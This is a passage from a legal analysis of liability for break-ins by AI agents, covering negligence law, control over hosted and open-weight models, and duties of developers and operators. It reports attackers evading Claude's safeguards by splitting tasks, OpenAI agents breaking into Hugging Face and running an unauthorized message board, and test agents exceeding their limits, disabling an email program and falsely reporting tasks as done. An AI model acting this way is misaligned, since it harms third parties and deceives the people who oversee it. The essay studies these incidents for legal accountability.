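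Since October 2026, security professionals verified by Anthropic have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its newer models, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. Verification establishes who the customer is, but a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login could still misuse the account, so the developer also needs to see how the account is used. An earlier version of the programme, set out in Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, required customers to let the company retain their data, even if they normally used a service that kept none.

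These companies have chosen most of their controls themselves. Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The government can help choose the partners, but the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory licensing scheme.

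Some attackers will get past the filters, and the developer then has to find them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing and splitting the attack into small steps that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Unlike Fortra, it didn't need a court's permission to cut the attackers off, because they were using its own service. If they had used only Metasploit, Rapid7 might never have known. But closing the accounts could not undo the break-ins, and it left the attackers free to try another model.

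### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't make users run its classifiers. It can publish a safer version later, but users can keep the old one. Legally and practically, published weights are much closer to the Metasploit framework than to a hosted model.

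Unlike Metasploit, which runs on an ordinary laptop, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company. That company can check identities and close accounts much as the developer of a hosted model can. Publishing the weights therefore transfers some control to hosting companies, although a criminal with the necessary hardware can avoid these companies.

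| | Open-source Metasploit | Licensed Cobalt Strike | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier choose the users? | No | Yes, except for users of stolen copies | Yes | No |
| Can it see what they do? | No | Rarely | Often | No |
| Can it cut off one user? | No | Usually when the licence expires | Yes, quickly | No |
| Can it withdraw the tool from everyone? | No | Slowly and incompletely | Yes | No |

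Johnson (2026), in *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go with open-source AI tools*, reports research by the security company CrowdStrike on a single hacker who used freely available software to breach three organisations in five days, improving the attack through human feedback. An open-source tool can still call a hosted model, as ARTEX does, so this isn't necessarily a case against published weights. If the tool calls a hosted model, the model's developer could cut the attacker off even though the toolmaker could not.

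### When the model refuses a defender

Safeguards on hosted models can also block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders tried to use commercial models to analyse the attacker's logs. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards blocked these requests because the logs contained real exploits and attack commands. The filters could not distinguish investigating a break-in from carrying one out. The attacking agents had been running with reduced refusals, so they faced fewer restrictions than the defenders. Hugging Face ended up analysing the intrusion largely with its own AI.

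Anthropic accepted a similar drawback when it launched Fable 5. Axios quotes its head of research product management, Dianne Penn, as saying that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might divert some legitimate security work to the weaker model. Verified access is supposed to reduce this problem, but it helps most if the defender has applied in advance, and a small company may not think to apply until intruders are already in its network.

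A good argument for published weights is that a defender who runs a model on her own computers doesn't depend on a supplier's filters or have to send the supplier her company's confidential logs. If courts judged developers only by the attacks they failed to prevent, developers would have reason to refuse more requests, because they would be liable for a successful attack but not for the hours an incident responder lost to a refusal.

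### Does control increase liability?

None of the toolmakers whose prosecutions appear in earlier sections sold a mainstream exploit framework such as Metasploit or Cobalt Strike. Those sections cover prominent cases and do not draw on a systematic search of court records, so they don't rule out that a court has held the maker of such a framework liable for a customer's crime. The 2023 order doesn't settle the question either, since Fortra was one of the injured parties and the order did not concern its own liability for attacks with its product.

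Control can affect liability by making precautions possible. Negligence depends on whether a defendant took reasonable care, and Rapid7 can't reasonably be expected to close a user's account when there isn't one. A developer that hosts its model can do more to prevent misuse. In case one, if the agent passes the shop owner's request on to the hosted model, the developer could refuse it. If the developer didn't, the rival's lawyer could argue that it had failed to take reasonable care.

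Control also gives the supplier knowledge of how its tool is misused. In a public response about one incident, Cobalt Strike (2021) said the product would "inevitably" fall into the wrong hands at times. This kind of general knowledge was not enough to make gun manufacturers liable for aiding traffickers. A hosted model's logs can give its developer far more specific knowledge, such as which customer attacked which company and on what day.

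The Supreme Court has been reluctant to find that a company has a duty to stop misuse just because it can. Twitter could have closed ISIS accounts, and Cox could have disconnected more music pirates, yet both won. Twitter's case concerned aiding and abetting and Cox's concerned copyright, so neither settles what a developer owes under state negligence law. They do suggest that a victim will have a weak case if the developer merely had control over the tool, and a better one if it ignored a specific warning.

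A supplier that gives up control of a tool may escape claims about what happened later, but it has to defend its decision to release the tool. If the operator in case one had run a downloaded copy of the model on its own server, the developer could not have refused the request. The rival could still ask what the developer's tests had shown before publication, and whether the developer could have kept the most dangerous version on its own computers. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should make it a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. The main hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires intent, so it does not cover negligence or recklessness.

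Music-sharing cases in the early 2000s also dealt with a distributor's control over its tool. Napster ran a central index that helped people share songs. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster was probably liable for its users' copyright infringement, partly because it could have blocked infringing files and users. Grokster and StreamCast then distributed sharing software that gave them much less control over users, and they won in the same court. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling because there was strong evidence that the companies had promoted their software for infringement. The Court treated their failure to develop filters as further evidence, but noted that this failure would not have been enough for liability by itself.

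These are copyright cases, and *Cox* has since weakened the idea that merely serving known infringers makes a supplier liable. They are still a sensible guide to thinking about published weights. A developer that gives up control for an honest reason, such as letting researchers study its model, is in a much better position than one that does so while seeking criminal users.

The law can't treat all hosted models alike either, because control is more useful in some cases than in others. In case two, the purchasing manager's request for wholesale prices would not alarm anyone, so a monitor would have to notice that the agent had taken a password from a collection of stolen ones. In case three, the developer had the most control and the weakest excuse for not using it, because it could see every command and had no customer's privacy to protect.

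### The incentive to look away

Suppose two developers host similar models. The first monitors its customers and closes 500 abusive accounts a month, but takes two days to read an alert about an attack on a water company. The second keeps no logs and receives no alerts. If liability depends on what a developer actually knew, the water company has a better case against the first developer, although the second did less to prevent attacks.

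Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover those risks. The problem is probably worst in criminal law, because a developer that never considered monitoring may not meet the strict test for wilful blindness.

Choosing not to know how a model is used is a weaker defence to negligence, because a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have found out. Failing to monitor a model that can break into company networks might itself be careless. But a victim still has to prove how the attack happened, and a developer without logs has less evidence to hand over.

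Courts have sometimes refused to accept deliberate ignorance as a defence. Aimster, another music-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges and argued that it could not know what they were copying. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this argument and treated the encryption as wilful blindness. A court should be more reluctant to find wilful blindness when an AI developer keeps no logs, because hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want a service that doesn't store their data.

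In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. A developer can therefore strengthen its filters after a break-in without giving the victim evidence of negligence. However, many courts don't extend this protection to the internal investigation that led to the repair, so a company worried about liability might decide not to investigate.

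Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact can't solve this problem and that government bodies or neutral experts must check whether developers are investigating risks properly. Requiring companies to monitor hosted models with strong hacking abilities would be a good start, because they could no longer gain by staying ignorant. But the requirement would also make publishing the weights more attractive to developers that wanted to avoid monitoring, unless regulators examined that decision too.

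## Negligence claims against the developer

A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* therefore expect most civil suits over rogue agents to rest on negligence. The victim still has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it. They also have to prove that the breach was both a factual and a legal cause of the break-in, and that they suffered a kind of damage that negligence law compensates. In the United States these rules are mostly state law, so outcomes can vary by state.

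Hugging Face would be an obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in the summer of 2026 that the company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). He did want some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

### Duty and other people's crimes

People and companies owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that they owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so the victim doesn't need a contract with the developer. Courts are much more reluctant to find a duty when a stranger's crime causes the harm.

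Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, on why foreseeable harm alone isn't enough for a trial. If it were, a jury could hold almost any shop liable for selling ordinary goods to the public, since a car dealer can foresee that some buyers will drive dangerously and a gun shop can foresee that some will shoot people. Judges therefore decide first whether the seller had any duty to screen its customers. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed shooting victims no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns. It was concerned about how many people could sue and how little control the manufacturers had over the people who fired the guns.

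Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should have to pay merely for releasing such a model. A general-purpose model has far more possible misuses than a narrow one, so they are harder for its developer to foresee and insure against. But he also calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse.

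Courts are more willing to find a duty if the defendant had a specific warning or controlled the wrongdoer. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover from a shop that had sold a rifle to her drunk ex-boyfriend, who then shot her. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from a training exercise on an island, allegedly while their supervisors were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty because its officers were in charge of the boys.

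*Dorset Yacht* is a good comparison for case three, in which the developer had sole charge of an agent it had set to work hacking. Case one is harder. The model did much more than teach the furniture shop owner to hack, since it chose and wrote the commands itself, and the developer's filters could have scanned his request. But no employee saw the request, whereas a K-Mart clerk dealt with the drunk customer in person.

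### Losses without physical damage

Under the economic loss rule, a person who carelessly causes someone else a purely financial loss usually doesn't have to pay for it. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), builders cut a power cable, which stopped work at a steel factory. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the profit on four more batches it would have made during the power cut, because the builders had not damaged anything used to make those batches.

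American courts apply a similar rule. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a company, and a lender who relied on the audit lost money. New York's highest court denied the lender's negligence claim, partly because one bad report could otherwise make the accountants liable to an unlimited number of people. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as when the defendant invited the plaintiff to rely on its advice. German law has a comparable limit, since its main negligence provision protects listed interests such as health and property but not wealth as such.

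The rule is a serious obstacle for hacking victims. When an agent copies a file, the original stays in place and the server keeps working, so the victim may spend $200,000 on investigators and lawyers without having any physical damage to repair. If the agent deletes the file, the victim has a better argument, but courts disagree over whether data is property that can be physically damaged. In insurance disputes, a federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that losing data could be physical damage, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data was not tangible property.

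Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without harming it. The company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself, but he concludes that existing tort law offers it no remedy. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court held that the emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked.

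Some courts have relaxed the rule for people whose data was stolen from a company that held it. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a hospital group's employees sue it for failing to protect personal information it had required them to provide. But the software firm in case three has never dealt with the developer, so it would find it harder to show a special relationship.

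### Negligent enablement of cybercrime

Victims of ordinary hacking have faced the same obstacles in trying to sue the company whose faulty software let the hacker in. In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime*, Rustad and Koenig (2005) proposed a new tort that would make a software vendor liable if its defective product enabled criminals to exploit known vulnerabilities. They argued that vendors were using one-sided licence agreements to pass the cost of insecure software on to users, and that contract law gave them no meaningful remedy. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005), they also proposed a limited duty for internet providers to remove or block continuing wrongs.

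Courts have not generally adopted the idea. Even before the proposal, South Carolina's Supreme Court had rejected a similar tort in *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), ruling that banks owed no duty to a man in whose name an impostor had obtained credit cards, because he wasn't their customer. But a federal judge in Tennessee let a comparable claim go ahead in *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007). *Cyber Torts*, a survey of US law, describes redress as severely restricted for some wrongs that involve third-party content and service providers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that software makers have rarely had to pay partly because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world, and partly because lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in writing software.

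A victim of an AI agent has a stronger case than Rustad and Koenig's software users in two respects. The model helps carry out the break-in, whereas an insecure program only has a weakness that a hacker can exploit, and the victim never agreed to the developer's licence. But the economic loss rule applies just as much, and in case one a criminal still comes between the developer and the victim. Reasonable care may be easier to define for AI developers, because they now measure how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work.

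### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

A defendant breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable person would. Judge Learned Hand set out one test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

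Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss, and a better filter would reduce the chance to 0.5%. The filter would cut the expected loss from $1 million to $250,000, saving $750,000. The developer is negligent for leaving out the filter if the filter costs $600,000, but not if it costs $900,000.

The cost must include what users lose. If the filter costs $600,000 to run and also blocks $300,000 worth of legitimate security work, the total is $900,000 and the developer may reasonably do without it. Ramakrishnan considers this flexibility one of negligence law's main advantages for general-purpose models, because a court can consider their benefits to people other than the developer. The result also depends heavily on the probabilities, which are often guesses. If the original risk was only 0.6%, the same filter would save only $50,000.

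The test works less well when the possible harm is greater than the developer's wealth. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with $5 billion in assets, a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage, and a choice of three levels of safety spending. The last three columns of the table are calculated from his figures and compare each spending level with the one before it.

| Safety level | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Extra expected harm prevented | Reduction in the company's own expected loss |
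|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

Hand's test requires all three levels. But the company can't lose more than its $5 billion, so if it had to pay whether or not it was careful, it would save money by stopping at the basic level. Negligence law gives it a reason to do more, because it can avoid liability altogether by being careful. If courts accepted the advanced level as reasonable, the company could spend an extra $40 million to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $50 million. Ramakrishnan believes negligence law would also encourage the comprehensive level, but by his own figures that level costs $190 million more than the basic one, and avoiding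 liability is worth only $50 million to the company.

### Evidence of reasonable care

Courts rarely have such exact numbers, so they look at what other companies do. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a developer is liable only if it fails to adopt well-established precautions. A developer that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability for a scam run on a jailbroken model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Industry practice is strong evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

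Law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if no known precaution could have prevented a model's behaviour, a court can't find the developer negligent for failing to take one. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can breach its duty by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all claimed that they took reasonable precautions, which is presumably an easier argument to make to a jury.

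A developer's published safety framework may also help a victim, because it records which risks the company foresaw and how it planned to address them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to have such frameworks. These must cover, among other risks, grave harm from models that act criminally without meaningful human oversight. If the developer in case three had promised to monitor every hacking test live and then left the run unwatched, the software firm would have good evidence of a breach. But courts generally don't treat a company's own rules as the legal standard, since a company with ambitious rules would then be worse off than one with none. Developers may still write vaguer frameworks to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

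*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI staff co-wrote before the Hugging Face intrusion, provides the most precise evidence so far. In the main experiment, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 without OpenAI's filters, under a programme for approved researchers, and it exploited the assigned flaw in 120 of 898 tasks. When they switched the default filters back on, the filters blocked the agent before it used any tool in 88.2% of cases. In the other 11.8%, the agent averaged 4.4 successful requests to the model, only looked around, and made no progress towards an exploit.

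*Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* predicts that anyone accusing OpenAI of negligence will cite this result, because the company ran its July test with the filters off. The result shows that an effective safeguard existed and that OpenAI knew about it. But the filters would have kept the test from measuring how well the models could hack, and the researchers had switched them off in their own main experiment for the same reason. A court is more likely to blame OpenAI for failing to isolate or monitor the test, since it could have done both without spoiling the measurement.

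In case one, the filters were compatible with the developer's business, so leaving them off would be much harder to defend. Even there, the figures don't prove that filters would have stopped the shop owner, because the researchers tested the filters with their standard prompts, and a determined user might disguise the attack as defensive testing.

The paper is also evidence of foreseeability. In a few runs, the agent abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and started searching the software for new ways in.

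Earlier warnings may persuade a jury more than benchmark scores. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications of the OpenAI-Hugging Face Postmortems* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), law professor Peter Salib discusses the OpenAI employee who found agents' unauthorized message board in May and removed it without raising an alarm. He suspects that staff weren't alarmed because they were used to agents trying such things. If he is right, a plaintiff could argue that the company had grown accustomed to a known danger. OpenAI could answer that the employee may have thought only one agent was using the board, which Salib also suggests is possible.

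In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. He expects disputes to focus on what companies knew and what guardrails they had, though he isn't sure he would call the models tigers without locks.

For case two, *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a standard that a court could apply without understanding how a model works. Before an agent does anything irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect an outsider, it would have to describe the action and get the user's approval. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask permission for some commands and network requests. With a similar check, the agent would have told the purchasing manager that it was about to log in with a salesman's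 password. The check would work only if she read the message, and people who see 50 such requests a day tend to approve them without reading them.

### Would the break-in have happened anyway?

To prove factual cause, the victim must show that the break-in probably wouldn't have happened if the developer had taken proper care. In case three that should be fairly easy, because an agent without an internet connection could not have reached the software firm. In case two, the supplier has to identify a safeguard the developer should have provided and show that it would have stopped the agent. If the safeguard is a request for approval, the developer could reply that the manager would have approved the login without reading the request.

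In case one, the developer might argue that the shop owner would have gone to another model. The overlaps that Wang and colleagues report give some idea of how strong this argument was in the spring of 2026. Other models exploited 94 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited. But for 47 of those 94, the only other model that succeeded was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available to a small group of vetted organisations. The remaining models therefore offered a substitute for fewer than half of the 120, and only with their filters off. The argument will become stronger as open-weight models improve, but a court would probably still want evidence that this particular user could have found another model that would do the task.

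If the developer kept no logs, Yao suggests a court should be able to assume the missing records would have helped the victim, or make the developer prove its case. That would be harsh on a company that had deleted its logs to protect its customers' privacy.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Legal cause limits how far a defendant's responsibility extends. When a careless act led to harm only through someone else's later crime, courts used to hold that the crime broke the chain of causation. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway spilled petrol in a street and a man ignited it by striking a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had started the fire on purpose.

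Modern courts are more likely to consider why the defendant's conduct was careless. If a precaution is meant to prevent a crime, the crime doesn't excuse a defendant who failed to take it, because otherwise the duty to take it would be pointless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington let security lapse even though criminals kept attacking tenants in the building's hallways. An intruder then assaulted and robbed a tenant, and the appeals court held the landlord liable.

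A crime can still break the chain of causation if it is unrelated to the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose a developer fails to filter requests for exploits, and a user has the model write a charming letter, which he uses to get into a pensioner's house and rob her. Robbery is foreseeable in a general sense, but a filter for exploits isn't meant to prevent it.

A misuse filter is meant to prevent crimes like the shop owner's in case one. So if a court decides that the developer had a duty to run one and carelessly failed to, his crime probably doesn't break the chain of causation. The developer's better argument is that it had no duty to protect strangers from its customers.

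Cases two and three have no intervening criminal. The thieves in case two posted the password before the agent began its task, and the manager asked only for prices. The agent chose to break in, but it is not a person whose crime could relieve the developer of responsibility. California's AB 316 also bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame, as the Independent Tribune notes.

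The developer would argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Yao points out that developers can't predict the exact steps an agent will choose, so a court that required them to foresee those steps would almost never find them liable. Some scholars believe it is enough to foresee that agents will sometimes pursue their goals by forbidden means. Yao agrees that this may establish a duty, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide the blame among several parties. Courts usually require a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. By that standard, a login with a stolen password was foreseeable by the autumn of 2026, after agents from several companies had used exposed credentials. Foreseeability would have been much harder to prove in 2024.

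### Which losses count

A negligence claim requires actual damage. The rival in case one has paid for an investigation and for letters to its customers, and the software firm in case three has a clean-up bill. The supplier in case two has lost the secrecy of its prices, which is difficult to value. These are all financial losses, so the economic loss rule could bar all three claims, even if the developer was plainly careless. Section 1030(g) of the CFAA covers the cost of investigating a break-in, but only if somebody violated the act, and a violation requires intent.

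The 40,000 customers in case one could also try to sue, but following the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), federal courts generally require more than a risk that someone will misuse their details in future. A victim with a physical injury is in a much better position. If an agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died because of the delay, the economic loss rule would not prevent the patient's family from suing.

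### A duty shaped by criminal law

Ramakrishnan calls these gaps in compensation "remedial black holes". He illustrates them with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money has no claim against the trader. Under existing law, a careless developer whose model defrauds a stranger is in the same position, although most people would see a great difference between the two cases.

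He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. In a break-in case, a court would borrow the CFAA's idea of unauthorized access. The victim would have to prove that the developer was careless, but not that anyone intended the access.

He gives several reasons. Leading developers have publicly promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and the governments may have held back from regulating them partly because of those promises. A developer is also more closely connected to its agent than an employer is to an employee, because it made the agent and shaped its behaviour. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, although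 their loss was purely financial. The claim alleged that the bank knew or should have known that the employee was likely to commit fraud.

This would help the victims in cases two and three most. Case three does not involve a release, but Ramakrishnan's argument about the developer's connection to its agent applies equally to an internal test, and he insists that liability rules cover such tests. Case one is less clear. An agent that hacks on its user's orders also does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but Ramakrishnan opposes any general duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud. A court would have to decide whether the agent broke in or only helped the shop owner do so.

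One objection is that the CFAA defines its crimes partly by the defendant's state of mind. A court would have to decide what it means for an agent to enter a system "intentionally", even though other courts have refused to treat agents as persons. It could judge by the agent's conduct, but judges might easily disagree about an agent that found a password and tried it. A cautious judge might also take the CFAA's bar on suits over negligently designed software as a reason to leave the matter to legislators, even though the bar doesn't apply to state law.

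Another objection is the possible scale of liability. A fault in one widely used model could lead agents to break into the computers of thousands of companies in a week, and courts developed the economic loss rule partly to avoid such open-ended claims. The duty Ramakrishnan describes is narrower than a general duty to prevent financial loss, because it covers only conduct that resembles a serious wrong and requires proof of carelessness. But it would not limit how many victims could sue over one careless decision.

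### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan also proposes making breach easier to prove. A victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the victim but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

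Courts already allow an inference of negligence when an accident is of a kind that usually results from it. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he didn't have to explain how it had got loose. Ramakrishnan thinks the victims of AI systems need similar help, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Independent experts may be reluctant to testify against developers, because many once worked for them and may still own shares in them, and evaluation groups depend on them for access to their models.

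The comparison with the barrel is imperfect. Barrels don't normally fall out of windows if people handle them properly, but nobody yet knows how to make a capable agent that never misbehaves, so a break-in might happen despite reasonable care. The low rate of break-ins in Anthropic's tests, for example, would not by itself show whether the company had been careful. The misunderstanding that left its models connected to the internet is much better evidence of that.

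It can also be unclear whether the model malfunctioned. In case one, it did what its user asked. In case three, the engineers wanted it to hack, but not to break into that server. In case two, the fault might lie in the operator's settings instead of the developer's training, so a rule that lets the jury infer the developer's negligence could lead it to blame the wrong company. The weaker version of the rule is easier to defend, because the developer can respond with its test results and the jury is free to believe them. The stronger version might in practice make developers pay for break-ins that reasonable care would not have prevented.

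### Does liability discourage safety research?

Both proposals would make it easier to sue developers, which could strengthen the incentive to avoid testing their models that Ramakrishnan himself warns about. A company that tests its model thoroughly can show the results to a jury as proof of care. But the same results may help a victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have a similar incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan finds that AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to do so.

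Lawmakers could increase the liability of developers that don't investigate risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer harms someone and had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. If the company had not hired these experts, its directors might have to pay personally after a catastrophe. He would also consider penalties for a developer that omitted a precaution a comparable company already used. This would encourage developers to copy good practice, but large developers might hesitate to adopt expensive safeguards if they would later be punished for abandoning them.

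Developers still have reasons to investigate incidents despite the risk of liability. A developer without test results has little evidence to show a jury in its defence, and investigating also helps companies keep customers and fix faults before they grow. Anthropic, for example, published the break-ins it found in its own tests, although a plaintiff could use them against it. But victims of such incidents had shown little interest in suing at the time, so Anthropic's openness doesn't show how developers will behave once a jury has awarded a victim a large sum.

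## Negligence claims against the operator and the user, and how losses are divided

The developer is rarely the only possible defendant. In case two, the operator gave the agent a browser and a command line, and the user, the purchasing manager, gave it the task. The supplier could sue either for negligence. It would have to prove the same elements as in a claim against the developer, and the economic loss rule would be just as much of an obstacle. But the operator and the user are closer to the break-in, because they decided what the agent could reach and what it was supposed to achieve.

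### What care an operator owes

An operator's simplest precaution is to give the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that collects prices needs a browser, but it probably doesn't need a command line, which lets it run almost any program, and it certainly doesn't need the whole company's passwords.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such limits. The researchers gave several agents email accounts and unrestricted command lines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. One had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its entire email program. The agents also refused some improper requests, such as one to help forge an email's sender. Because the researchers were trying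 to cause failures, the study doesn't show how often such failures would occur in an ordinary office. Still, an operator that gives an agent the same freedom will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a problem.

An operator can also require approval for risky steps, as Yao recommends, along with spending limits and a cap on how many actions an agent can take before someone checks its progress. Yao would let a court assign more of the blame to a user who knowingly turns the approvals off, but would not treat her choice as permission for everything the agent then does.

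Operators also need logs, which should record what the computer did, not just what the agent reported. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Logs help most after the event, and Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that make decisions quickly, on a large scale and in ways nobody can interpret. Someone therefore needs to be able to stop the agent at once, which may mean cutting its network connection and cancelling its passwords as well as closing the program.

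Alston & Bird advise companies to keep an inventory of their agents, including any that staff installed without permission, and to rehearse how they would respond if one broke into another company's systems. A small business can't do all of this. A court would expect more from a security firm whose agent carries hacking tools than from a florist who uses a ready-made agent to answer emails.

### A scanner that leaves the agreed network

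Penetration testing firms have long faced a simpler version of this problem. Suppose a firm agrees to test 40 of a hospital's servers, but an employee mistypes an address and the firm's scanner crashes the booking system of a dentist unconnected to the hospital. The dentist would ask whether a second person had checked the addresses and why nobody stopped the scan when her system failed. Her case is fairly easy to prove because the wrong address is still in the scanner's settings.

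Now suppose the firm enters all 40 addresses correctly, but uses an agent that gets into the dentist's system with a password it found. Alston & Bird consider a similar case and think it would be hard to prove criminal intent unless the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent too much access. Those facts would also be good evidence of negligence. Entering the correct addresses may be enough care with an ordinary scanner, which contacts only the addresses in its settings, but a firm using an agent should also block the agent's connections to all other addresses.

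### Three kinds of instruction

The user's liability depends mostly on what the user asked for. The furniture shop owner in case one expressly ordered a break-in, so the rival doesn't need negligence law to sue him. It can sue under the CFAA if its losses are large enough, and perhaps under trade secret law if it kept its customer list confidential. The main obstacle may be that he has no money to pay a judgment, which would give the rival a reason to sue the operator and the developer too.

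A vague order can be negligent if the risk is obvious. Suppose a landlord tells an agent, "Find out where else my tenant is applying for a flat, I don't care how," and the agent reads the tenant's email. The landlord may not have thought about hacking, so a prosecutor might fail to prove intent. In a negligence case, it is enough that a reasonable person would have seen the danger. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should apply such objective standards to AI generally, because an AI agent has no intentions for a court to examine.

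An ordinary order can also go badly wrong. Yao reports that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a more harmful example, in which a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business and it steals people's identities through phishing emails. The agent also hides what it has done, so the user couldn't have discovered it by taking reasonable care. She has not been negligent, and the victims would have to sue someone else.

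The purchasing manager in case two falls somewhere between the landlord and Weil's user. If she knew the prices were behind a login, that would help show she was careless, and it could also matter to a prosecutor. Otherwise, her request was ordinary. If she was careless, the restaurant chain would be liable for her mistake because she made it while doing her job.

### Is the operator the agent's employer?

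The chain would be liable for the manager under respondeat superior, the most familiar kind of vicarious liability. An employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer itself was careful. If this rule also covered AI agents, the supplier could recover from the operator without proving that the operator made a mistake.

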